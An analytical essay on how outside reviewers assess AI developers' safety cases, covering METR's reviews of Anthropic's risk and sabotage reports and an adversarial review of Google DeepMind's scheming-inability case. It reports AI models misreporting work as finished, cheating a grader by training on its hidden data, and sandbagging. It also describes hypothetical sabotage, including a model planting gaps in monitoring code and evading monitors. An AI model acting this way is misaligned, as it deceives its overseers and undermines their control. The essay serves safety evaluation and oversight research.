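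METR said that without the outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if Anthropic had not supplied enough. The same flaws in the same survey could therefore have received a worse rating in February than they did in May. A rating of "no critical issues" means that the conclusion held up, whatever the quality of the survey. To its credit, METR scored the reasoning separately from its agreement with each claim. It agreed that the risk was very low but rated the reasoning as having significant issues, and it was uncertain whether the model's inability to fully automate research was enough to make the risk low.

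The later evidence was also unavailable in February. Months of uneventful public use exist only because Anthropic had already released the model, and there is no such record for a model that stays inside the company. METR's agreement therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 much more than the method Anthropic used to reach it.

METR expected Anthropic to correct two issues, by disclosing the missing answer and adding the word "modest", and dropped them from the updated version of its review. The corrections would make the description of the survey accurate but could not make the survey more informative, since the lowest available answer would still be "below 50%".

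### Whether Anthropic changed its method

Anthropic published the next survey, on Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, after METR had sent it objections but before METR published its review. This time Anthropic reported the original answers. One of 18 participants thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, and four thought there was a 50% chance of one after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall after a clarifying dialogue, "as they did in the last model release", but it didn't hold one.

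Leaving the answers unchanged was an improvement. The suspicion was less well founded, because the numbers had fallen in February after Anthropic asked only people who had given high answers to clarify them, which is little evidence of what would happen if it asked everyone.

The two surveys also show how one-sided follow-up can distort a trend. The number of worried staff appears to rise from none in the February risk report to as many as five in the April results, largely because the February figure reflects answers after follow-up and the April figure reflects answers before it. The original answers barely changed, from five of 16 to at most five of 18. Mythos Preview was a much stronger model, so some increase in concern would have been reasonable, and the samples are too small to rule out an increase.

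By April the survey mattered less. Anthropic's main reason for ruling out full automation was now its everyday experience with the model, as judged by its Responsible Scaling Officer from talking to staff and observing their work. The company admitted that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgement. METR could find the survey's faults by examining the questionnaire and answers, but an executive's overall impression gives a second reviewer much less to check. Under Anthropic's current policy, the same officer also helps decide whether a risk report is adequate.

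In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, Anthropic reported no survey on replacing junior researchers. It again relied mainly on everyday use of the model, along with the trend in its models' capabilities and unpublished measures of how much AI was speeding up its work. It supported the evidence from everyday use with a sample of 886 uses. In 41 of them, for example, the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't.

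Counts like these are better evidence than a few hand-picked anecdotes. But Anthropic used Claude to search the sample for mistakes, which could only support the view that the model falls short of a human researcher. A search through 886 pieces of work by a new employee would find mistakes too, and without that comparison the figure of 41 is hard to interpret. Anthropic partly made up for this by also describing a few sessions of roughly average value, most of which went well.

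METR's outside tests gave limited reassurance. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate cutting-edge research projects lasting several weeks, but it wanted more time, tests and information to be confident.

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), substantial numbers of Anthropic's engineers were saying by August that AI might fully replace junior employees within several months. Anthropic had also introduced a new test, CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the underlying cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. An unreleased model scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thought that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. A second reviewer should ask whether Anthropic chose 85%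 before or after it saw the scores. Anthropic also left out problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve, which keeps the test from saturating but means that 62.8% probably understates the share of ordinary problems the model can solve.

Anthropic did more to address the gaps in its argument. In April it began assessing faster progress separately from full automation, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August the company saw signs of such acceleration. The August report also covered fields other than AI, as METR had wanted, though its robotics estimate came from a single interview.

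### Checks for surveys and other evidence

A second reader should ask for the whole questionnaire, including its title, instructions and headings. The reader can then show it to someone who knows nothing about the project and ask which answer the company was hoping for. If that person can tell, the wording isn't neutral. The reader can run the same test on the instructions given to human graders or to an AI model that scores transcripts.

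The survey's answer options also have to be fine enough to support the claim, because analysis can't recover a distinction that the form didn't allow. If a developer says that a risk is very low, respondents must have been able to say so, or to say that it is 5% or 30% instead.

Any follow-up should send the same message to people who answered yes and people who answered no, and the developer should keep the answers from before and after the follow-up. In a large survey, a random sample is enough. Suppose 30 of 300 people say yes and 270 say no. The developer could contact all 30 who said yes and a random sample of 30 who said no. If two people in that sample meant yes, about 18 of the 270 probably did, and checking only the people who said yes would have missed them all.

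The same applies to automated tests. In April, software checked every run of Anthropic's research tests for problems, and staff also reviewed the top-scoring runs by hand. Models can get high scores by cheating, as Mythos Preview had done on one test by training on the grader's hidden data. Scores can also be wrongly low. Anthropic had found a bug that limited models to a fifth of the text they could handle at once, although fixing it did not change Anthropic's conclusions about Opus 4.6.

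Anthropic's response to another bug in June was a good example of a two-sided check. Processor speed had been affecting scores on a test of how much a model could speed up the training of a smaller one. Anthropic reran the test on all its recent models and published the old and new scores together. Of the eight models with old scores, seven scored higher on the rerun, one of them by 59%, so checking only suspiciously high scores would have missed most of the error.

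Finally, the developer should report missing answers as missing. It can show how much they matter by counting them all as no and then all as yes. For Opus 4.6, that would have given a narrow range of zero to one out of 16. Had five people not answered, the same phrase, "none of the participants", could have hidden up to five who believed that the model met the threshold.

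## Building the case against safety: an outside review of Google DeepMind

Even carefully gathered evidence can fail to support the conclusion a developer draws from it. An adversarial reader looks for such failures, much as Leveson wants safety analysis to start from how a system could cause harm.

The reader first goes through the argument step by step and writes down every defeater. For the simulated networks, these would include the single attempt per network and the unexplained 20% threshold. The reader then puts the argument aside and works out how the model could do damage. For example, a model that can't break into a well-defended network may still get in if a busy employee gives it an administrator's password. Someone who only checked the break-in test might never think of this.

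Finally, the reader builds the most serious doubts into a counter-case, an argument, backed by its own evidence, that the safety case doesn't justify its conclusion. A developer given a list of 20 doubts can answer the 15 easiest and appear responsive. That's harder with a counter-case, which explains how a few particular doubts would leave the conclusion unjustified. The counter-case doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous. For the networks, it could argue that the success rate after ten attempts might be anywhere from 10% to 65%, and that nothing in the developer's evidence narrows the range.

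### Whether arguing the other side improves judgement

Psychologists have tested a simple version of this method, called "consider the opposite". In 1984 Lord, Lepper and Preston tried it on people weighing new evidence about social issues or checking their impression of someone's personality. It reduced bias more than asking people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

*Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) applied the idea to anchoring. An experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel to 60 German mechanics and car dealers. He told half of them he thought it should sell for 2,800 marks, and the other half 5,000. Half of each group then gave their own valuation, and the two averages were 1,043 marks apart. He first asked the remaining experts for arguments against his figure, and their averages were only 347 marks apart, so listing objections had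 removed about two-thirds of the anchor's effect.

Their second experiment is less encouraging for adversarial reviewers. In it, 31 students estimated the chances of political events after seeing a high or a low number. Students who first listed reasons why an event would happen gave higher estimates, and those who listed reasons why it wouldn't gave lower ones, whichever number they had seen. One-sided arguing therefore moves an estimate whether or not it needs correcting, and Mussweiler and colleagues warn in a note that considering the opposite can distort an accurate judgement. A second reader who has already seen a developer's figure of 2% should write down why it might be too low and why it might be too high.

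More recently, *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study with 1,968 participants, found that debiasing weakened anchoring, while rewards for accuracy made little or no difference. Its results fit poorly with Mussweiler's explanation that a number brings to mind facts that agree with it, so the technique may work for some other reason.

One person can argue the other side for a whole group. *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk) describes more than 20 years of research in which groups with an assigned devil's advocate outperformed groups that relied on expert advice without built-in conflict. In the paper's own study, devil's advocacy groups considered more alternatives and chose better recommendations.

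Sincere disagreement seems to work better still. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group knew that one agreed with the position they had to argue, knew that another disagreed with it, and didn't know what the third believed. The sincere dissenter did better than all three on the number and quality of the solutions people produced. One possible reason, suggested by earlier research, is that people facing a devil's advocate mostly think of more support for the view they already hold.

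The devil's advocate who believed the argument is the most relevant case for AI companies. This person held the same view as the sincere dissenter but helped less, perhaps because everyone knew that disagreeing was their job. A company that makes its most worried researcher the official critic could, for the same reason, make that researcher easier to ignore.

A written counter-case may avoid some of this problem. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth distinguished ten minutes of devil's advocacy from spending several days writing out why a decision is wrong and then answering questions about it. She thought the longer exercise was about as close as a group could get to real dissent without a real dissenter.

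### Google DeepMind's argument

In April 2026 Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and five co-authors published a full adversarial review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. In the safety case, from May 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend.

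Google DeepMind argued that, to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness. Situational awareness means that the model knows facts about itself and its surroundings and can use them. The company then argued from test results that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

If a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm, showing that it lacks either one is enough. But this argument can fail if one ability alone is sufficient. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 12% chance that the model has enough stealth and a separate 12% chance that it has enough situational awareness. If severe harm requires both, the chance that the model can cause it is about 1.4%, though this figure is likely too low because the two abilities probably tend to occur together. If either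 ability is enough, the chance is about 23%. The reviewers wanted Google DeepMind to show that the model lacked both, so that the conclusion would hold even if the model needed only one.

### How the reviewers worked

The review team had six members, who each worked about one day a week for three months, or about four person-months in total. Between them they knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. The authors came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London.

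They used Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield developed with the computer scientist John Rushby. Every claim must rest on evidence or on smaller claims, with an explicit argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The goal is a case so well supported that no credible doubt could change its conclusion.

Each team member first read Google DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down doubts. Together, these lists already contained many of the problems the team later worked out in detail, and the members could already see that the case was incomplete. Those with more experience of AI, testing and safety engineering found more problems. A company with little time could therefore learn a good deal by having a few experienced people read its safety case separately for a day or two.

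At the end, the reviewers went back to the first lists and found several points they had never developed. One was that the case addressed whether the model could scheme but not whether it was inclined to. Another was that a model wouldn't need stealth if monitoring was poor. Without the lists, the reviewers might have forgotten both points.

### Twenty defeaters, half of them Google DeepMind's own

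The reviewers had trouble establishing what the case claimed. Its headline claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the text mostly discussed harm through scheming and used the weaker phrase "almost certainly incapable". The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by Google DeepMind or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It also didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or causes thousands of casualties.

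Two members then each took one branch of the argument, listed its defeaters and criticised the other's list. The published list has 20 defeaters, and Google DeepMind had already identified 10 of them. The company had acknowledged, for example, that a model might act too fast for human overseers and that its tests had very few human results for comparison.

The reviewers' main complaint about the ten known defeaters was that Google DeepMind had listed them and still concluded that the case would hold in the near future, without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why that risk was acceptable. Disclosing these weaknesses is useful to readers but doesn't repair the argument, so the review's contribution wasn't limited to the defeaters that Google DeepMind had missed.

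The most important new defeater was that the tests mostly examined the model by itself, whereas employees would use it with other software that could supply some of what it lacked. A prompt might tell the model where it was running, and a memory file might let it build up knowledge over several sessions. The model could also carry out a chain of actions that each look harmless to a monitor but together do damage. A model that fails a stealth test by itself might need much less stealth in such a system.

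### Tracing routes to harm

The reviewers also worked out four routes to severe harm, to see whether each required the abilities Google DeepMind had tested. In the first, a misaligned model that helps write monitoring software leaves small gaps in it, and a more capable successor exploits them months later. In the second, employees hand over more and more work until nobody understands the systems well enough to notice a problem. The third is a direct attack by the model, and the fourth begins with an employee's mistake.

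In one scenario for the fourth route, a coding assistant changes how a service handles traffic. The description of the change is plausible, the automated checks pass and a human reviewer approves it. An ordinary variation in traffic then sets off a chain of failures in Google Cloud that affects payment companies, airlines and hospitals. A model could cause this without stealth or situational awareness, though both might help.

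This scenario contradicts the headline claim but not the narrower claim about scheming. Barrett and colleagues were right to test the headline claim as written, because they had asked about it before starting and understood its breadth to be deliberate. Readers also tend to remember the headline, and Anthropic and other developers sometimes make similarly broad claims. Someone who only wants to know whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could have schemed successfully can give the fourth route little weight.

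The first route is more of a threat to the narrower argument. The reviewers thought people couldn't reliably check the volume of code a model produces, so a saboteur would not need to be as stealthy as a top human. They rated this route's plausibility low to moderate but rising. The rating is their own judgement, and a record of how many planted flaws Google's code reviewers catch would be better evidence.

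### Two accidents as counter-examples

Google DeepMind based its stealth threshold on a comparison with employees. If ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm, a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do such harm. The reviewers looked for cases in which ordinary oversight had failed to stop people with much less skill.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. The reviewers cite estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. In each case, one bad change got past the normal checks and into a system with enormous reach, without anyone in the company having to hide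 anything.

The Knight Capital loss is less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so it doesn't meet their definition. CrowdStrike does, but it may not meet Google DeepMind's. In another paper, Google DeepMind described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and declined to set a threshold. The counter-example therefore depends partly on a definition that the reviewers had to write themselves. Google DeepMind could have prevented this dispute by defining severe harm in the safety case.

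Both events were also accidents. They show that a single approved change can do enormous damage, but companies often release faulty updates, and very few cost billions. A saboteur would have to know which fault would spread and get that one approved.

The reviewers only briefly mention a third case, which is arguably the best of the three. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion after one of its traders hid unauthorised bets. The trader deliberately deceived the bank under ordinary oversight, and the loss was well above $1 billion. The deception required some stealth, so the case is evidence against Google DeepMind's high threshold but doesn't show that stealth is unnecessary.

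### What the cited sources supported

The reviewers next read the two works that Google DeepMind's safety case had cited when it described the need for basic situational awareness as "expert consensus". One, a 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra, supports the idea that a model needs some awareness to scheme deliberately, but doesn't specify how much. The other, by Richard Ngo and colleagues, also describes failures that require no awareness, such as a model exploiting flaws in the way its developer rewards it. According to the reviewers, the safety case drew on that paper but left out those failures.

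The safety case listed "threat modelling and examples" as its evidence for the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees had historically been good enough.

These findings are among the most convincing in the review because they don't depend on Assurance 2.0 or on anyone's definition of severe harm, and a sceptical reader can check them in an afternoon by reading the papers. Any second review should include this check, even if the reviewers have time for nothing else.

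### Grading the tests

Google DeepMind had run five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness. The reviewers gave each claim that rested on these tests one of five grades: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, or disconfirmation.

| Claim in the safety case | Reviewers' grade |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming would require | Moderate |
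| The model does worse than humans on the stealth tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model fails the awareness tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks enough situational awareness to cause severe harm | Weak |

The grades fall as the claims move from test results to what the model could do in real use. Two of the stealth tests provided most of the evidence. In one, the model had to do something forbidden and hide it, and in the other it had to phrase prohibited content so that an automated monitor missed it. A model with excellent stealth should have done better on both. A third test required long-term strategy, so a model could fail it simply by planning badly.

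The reviewers counted about three distinct tests among the 11 awareness tests. In nine of the 11, the model had to realise that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers also pointed out that a model that understood its situation well enough might still fail because it gave up too early or used its tools badly.

### What a failed test is worth

The reviewers chose a grade by asking how much more they would expect a result if the claim were true than if it were false. As a number, this comparison is a likelihood ratio. Suppose a model without dangerous stealth fails a test 95% of the time, and a model with it fails only 5% of the time (these numbers are invented). A failure is then 19 times as likely if the model lacks dangerous stealth (0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19).

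A reader who was 80% confident that the model was incapable had odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio gives 76 to 1, so the failed test raises the reader's confidence to about 99%.

But a capable model might fail half the time, perhaps because the testers prompted it badly or because it was sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than it could). The ratio is then 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9, the odds become 7.6 to 1, and confidence rises only to about 88%. The test result is the same, and only the assumption about how a capable model would behave has changed. Nobody has a collection of models known to be good at scheming to check that assumption against.

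Treating related tests as independent makes the problem worse. If a model fails 11 independent tests, each with a ratio of 1.9, the ratios multiply to about 1,165 and 80% confidence rises to 99.98%. If the 11 amount to only three independent tests, the combined ratio is about 7 and confidence rises to about 96%. Sandbagging would limit confidence further, because a model that hides an ability on one test will probably hide it on the next. If there is a 50% chance that a capable model would deliberately fail every test, no number of failures can give a combined ratio above 2.

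For similar reasons, Barrett and colleagues did not publish such figures. The probabilities would have been highly subjective, and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results applied to real use, and multiplying probabilities can't settle either question. The two members who weighed the evidence valued the process because it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but they said the outputs "were not directly useful".

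The reviewers were right not to publish a single number, because other people would have quoted it without its assumptions. But words like "moderate" hide disagreement. If one reviewer thinks a capable model would fail a test 10% of the time and another thinks 60%, their ratios are 9.5 and about 1.6, yet both might agree to "moderate". Publishing both estimates would show where the reviewers differ, and the developer could then look for evidence on that point.

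### The three counter-cases

The team brainstormed possible counter-cases and developed the three most promising. In all three, they argued that the safety case hadn't justified the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm, not that the model would cause it.

The first counter-case is that the test results can't show that the abilities are absent. It has six parts, and the reviewers thought any one of them would be enough if it was strong. Two of the parts are the narrowness of the awareness tests and the lack of any precaution against sandbagging. Google DeepMind could reply that a model with no situational awareness wouldn't know when to sandbag, but that reply assumes what the tests are supposed to establish.

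In their counter-case, the reviewers also wrote that safety engineers typically have to show that the probability of such a severe failure is around one in a billion, and that no known method can do this by testing a system only from the outside. If so, no developer could pass with test results alone, however good the tests were. This is a serious objection to relying on tests, but it would apply equally to a much worse case than Google DeepMind's.

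The second counter-case concerns human oversight. The safety case was based on the assumption that people would supervise the model at least as well as they supervise employees, but it didn't specify who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or who could shut it down. A model can also produce more than anyone can read, and many copies can make the same mistake at once. In one Google DeepMind test, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

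Oversight has become more important since then. Google DeepMind says it monitors the reasoning and actions of a later model, Gemini 4 Argon, and stops it when necessary. An argument that relies on this monitoring needs evidence about how often the monitors miss things, and the 2025 case didn't provide that evidence.

The third counter-case is that product tests aren't enough without evidence about the organisation behind the product. Developers keep updating their models, so a result for one version may not apply to the next. A model that employees use to write software might also alter the software that tests it. And managers under commercial pressure might weaken oversight after the tests are over. These worries are reasonable, and industries such as aviation expect evidence on them. But a research paper would rarely include a company's procedures for controlling updates, and Google may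 have had good ones. Here the reviewers showed only that an outsider couldn't rely on the paper alone, which is a weaker finding than a flaw in the tests.

### How far to trust the review

The reviewers said they had judged the safety case by the standard for a document that supports a release decision, though they couldn't establish whether it had supported one. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without the usual safety report. The safety case followed in May. The model card, a summary of the model's abilities and safety that Google published later, cited the safety case when stating that an experimental version had not reached the company's alert threshold. Yet in November, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still described the company's approach to misalignment risk as exploratory.

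If the safety case was only a research exercise, it is unfair to mark it down for having no hazard log or plan for updates. The findings about its sources and tests would hold either way. Google DeepMind could have avoided the confusion by adding a sentence stating the document's purpose.

The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind beyond some clarification of the headline claim before the project and a chance for the company to comment on a draft near the end. As a result, they spent part of their four person-months reconstructing material the company might have been able to send them, such as a description of the whole system. They thought that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early, asked for the missing material and spent their time on that instead.

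The reviewers also set out to show that the system wasn't safe to deploy, in order to counter the authors' confirmation bias. This approach can create the same bias in the other direction, as the fingerprint examiners' changed answers suggest. Writing for three months probably made the reviewers more like sincere dissenters than people playing a part in a meeting, but it also gave them time to become attached to their criticisms.

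There are small signs of this in the text. When the reviewers graded the stealth tests, they called two of them weak evidence for Google DeepMind's claim. In the first counter-case, they treat the same two tests as weak evidence against it. That may be the better reading of the test in which models swayed people's decisions, but the reviewers don't explain the change. In one passage they write that Google DeepMind required top human-level situational awareness, when its threshold was only "basic". A list of possible targets gives Google Cloud's revenue as $400 billion, a figure the review elsewhere gives for the whole company. These problems don't change the main findings, but a colleague with no stake in the criticism might have caught them.

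The list of 20 defeaters doesn't rank them by importance either. It includes both a noisy human comparison and the much more serious objection that the tests examined the wrong system. By contrast, METR's labels for the problems with Anthropic's survey showed which ones could change the conclusion.

Bloomfield helped create Assurance 2.0, which is another reason for some caution. He knows the method better than almost anyone, but he also has an interest in showing that it finds problems. Some of the faults are departures from a format that Google DeepMind hadn't agreed to follow. The reviewers said that the gaps reflected the state of the field, and praised the case as unusually explicit about its structure and weaknesses.

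It would help to know how many faults the same team would find in a good safety case. If it would list about 20 there too, then finding 20 here has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is almost no evidence about Google DeepMind. The team could test this by applying the same method, with the same instruction to find fault, to a case that experienced safety engineers already consider sound.

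## Settling disagreements, and what reviews have changed

The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case had little contact with the company and published their objections 11 months after the safety case. Anthropic, by contrast, answered many of METR's objections while METR's reviews were still under way and revised some of its reports in response, so outsiders can trace what many of the objections changed.

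### From an objection to a revised report

A reviewer who raises a useful objection identifies the sentence it concerns, explains what is wrong with it and states how much the fault matters. The developer can then supply evidence, change the text or explain why it disagrees. The reviewer withdraws the objection, keeps it or changes its severity, and records the reason.

Suppose a reader objects that the model in the network example had only one attempt at each simulated network. The developer could produce records showing that the model breaks into the same ten networks every time, weaken its claim from "cannot reliably break in" to "rarely broke in on a first attempt", or delete the claim. The reader might withdraw the objection in any of these cases, but only the records give more reason to think the model is safe. The number of withdrawn objections is therefore a poor measure of how much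 a safety case has improved.

METR went through the whole review process with Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Sabotage here means harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic sent METR the report on 11 February 2026, METR returned a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic supplied a revised report on 3 March. METR published two reviews, both titled *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*. The first assesses the February text and the second assesses the March text. Both have an appendix listing the objections METR dropped after the revision.

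METR advised readers to use the February review, just as it later recommended the original version of its May review. It expected Anthropic's public version to match the March text in content, though perhaps not word for word, and said it would publish another review if any differences materially affected its opinions. Without that promise, Anthropic could have received a better assessment for changes that never reached the public. Readers still can't always judge whether a reply that convinced METR would have convinced them, because METR described Anthropic's private replies but did not reproduce them.

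### What inside and outside readers of the pilot report caught

METR's first review of this kind was of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which rated the sabotage risk from the company's models as very low but not fully negligible. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger reviewed the report for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, and METR's outside review took about ten weeks.

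METR's most valuable catch came from asking Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not directly rewarded or punished what the model wrote in its chain of thought. Written reasoning is weaker evidence of a model's aims if training has shaped it. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first replied that the amount of such training was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report.

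The evidence was Anthropic's own, so its staff could have found the mistake without METR. The internal team was drafting its review around the same time, and nothing in METR's account suggests that the team had already corrected the answer. Outsiders have to ask about things that insiders think they know, and in this case asking prompted someone to check.

METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to its list, a form of blind reading. Anthropic agreed and called for volunteers, but METR completed only one interview before publication. That employee's beliefs were broadly consistent with the company's answers, which is mildly reassuring at best.

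In other respects, the internal team was better placed. Anthropic gave METR estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. METR could not verify them directly, though someone with access to the training records probably could have. But METR had tested several Claude models itself, and Anthropic let it ask Apollo Research what Apollo had observed in an early version of Opus 4.

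It is harder to say which reader deserves credit for the objections to the argument itself, because METR had read a draft of the internal review and a few of its staff had commented informally on earlier drafts of the report. A fair comparison would have required each reader to submit a list of objections before seeing the other's.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones. Some of these 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 no longer appeared. One remaining issue was that Opus 4 might recognise when it was being tested more often than Anthropic allowed for, which made METR doubt the company's tests for misalignment. METR also thought Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or training data.

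Bowman and colleagues published before resolving every disagreement because they considered the matter timely. That was reasonable for a practice report on models already in use, and publishing the reviews alongside it let readers see the open disputes. Timeliness would be a much weaker reason to leave disagreements unresolved in a report meant to inform a release decision, because an unresolved objection might justify delaying the release.

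### What six days of revision could fix

METR's February review of the Opus 4.6 report lists eight significant issues and 15 minor ones, and its March review lists six significant issues and nine minor ones. Anthropic returned a revised report six days after receiving the draft review, and it could have addressed all eight of the issues that disappeared by rewriting or explaining something.

Most of the objections that needed new experiments remained. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from its assessment. METR had three significant objections to the reasoning behind this claim in February and still had all three in March, and it recorded its own view as "uncertain" both times. It wanted to know how often the model recognised that a scenario was artificial and how that affected its behaviour, which redrafting could not answer.

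One omission that looked easy to fix also remained uncorrected. Anthropic's pilot report had listed the assumptions that would have to hold for its conclusion to cover other models. One was that no other major AI developer used a Claude model at scale in a way that might give the model more opportunity for sabotage than it had at Anthropic. The Opus 4.6 report left this assumption out. METR rated the omission significant in both reviews, because the argument about sabotage at other developers would be much weaker if the assumption were false. METR had reviewed the pilot report, which probably made the omission easier to spot.

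Both times, METR agreed overall that the risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

### Later reviews, and other developers

METR's two reviews of the February 2026 section on automated research followed the same pattern. In the updated review, METR left out the two issues it expected Anthropic to correct, but still wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

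On 20 October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues published a less ambitious review, of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. They called it "relatively lightweight", and had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions. Anthropic's feedback led METR to make small changes to the review's wording and method, but not to its conclusions. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi wrote that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that risk was low.

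In its November review of the August section on automated research, METR came closer to disagreeing with the conclusion. It found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR had doubts about the early warning threshold but still accepted that catastrophic risk was low.

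Anthropic's position was also changing. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, reports that a few days before METR published, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress. METR's questions could have contributed to the change, because the two organisations had been exchanging evidence since August. But Anthropic's models had also improved since July, and either explanation fits the timing.

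Other developers provide much less to compare. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment of the danger that AI agents inside companies could operate outside their developers' control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wrote the assessment itself, so it had no developer's argument to correct. Earlier, when METR evaluated GPT-5, it gave OpenAI a list of assumptions to confirm, much like the one it gave Anthropic. The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case examined a developer's own argument, but only one version of it. Nearly all the evidence about revisions therefore concerns one company that invites review and one organisation that does most of the reviewing.

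| Report | Reader | Main objections | Revisions | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team | Doubts about parts of the argument and evidence | Some disagreements still open at publication | Endorsed the risk estimate |
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | METR | Model may recognise tests; difficulty of sabotage unexplained | Answer about training pressure corrected; issues fell from 23 to 12 | Agreed that risk was low |
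| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, 11 February 2026 | METR | Tests for misalignment may miss problems; little evidence on the limits of the model's abilities | Draft review led to the March text | Agreed that risk was very low but not negligible |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, 3 March 2026 | METR | The same two | Two significant and six minor issues removed | Unchanged |
| February 2026 Risk Report, automated research | METR | Weak staff survey; gaps in the argument | One significant and one minor issue removed | Agreed that risk was very low, but not that the report established it |
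| August 2026 Risk Report, misalignment | Jurkovic and colleagues | Methods | Small changes to METR's own review | Agreed that risk was low |
| August 2026 Risk Report, automated research | METR | Acceleration understated; warning threshold plausibly crossed | Anthropic promised its own analysis | Agreed that risk was low |

### What kinds of mistake the reviews corrected

Many of the corrections concerned wording. Anthropic's February text on Opus 4.6 had combined two claims about misalignment spreading between copies of the model: that staff would notice a large spread, and that a spread nobody noticed would not be catastrophic. METR asked Anthropic to separate them because a reader could accept one and reject the other, and METR dropped the objection after the revision. It also dropped two complaints about sentences that Anthropic had not explained. Corrections like these make an argument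 easier to check but rarely change anyone's estimate of the risk.

Missing evidence mattered more, and the public saw only part of what Anthropic supplied. Anthropic had scanned its training environments (the simulated tasks in which models earn rewards) for any that might encourage a model to seek power. METR at first considered the information about this scan significantly inadequate. Anthropic then told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments, and that people had done a basic check and found that these looked no worse than the rest. METR then lowered the issue's severity to minor.

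METR withdrew three other objections to the same report entirely because of private replies. By March, Anthropic had added enough to its report to settle one of the three publicly. METR labelled the other two as relying on private evidence, but readers have to trust METR about what that evidence showed.

In one test in the report, Opus 4.6 did better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic privately told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true score was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report contained mistakes nobody had caught. That seems right, since even an error that made the model look dangerous is a sign that checking was imperfect.

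The clearest overclaim was the pilot's claim that training pressure was "negligible". Another was Anthropic's summary of its staff survey on Opus 4.6, which METR called somewhat overstated in both sabotage reviews. The August report's account of acceleration is probably a third, though Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking how far it fell short.

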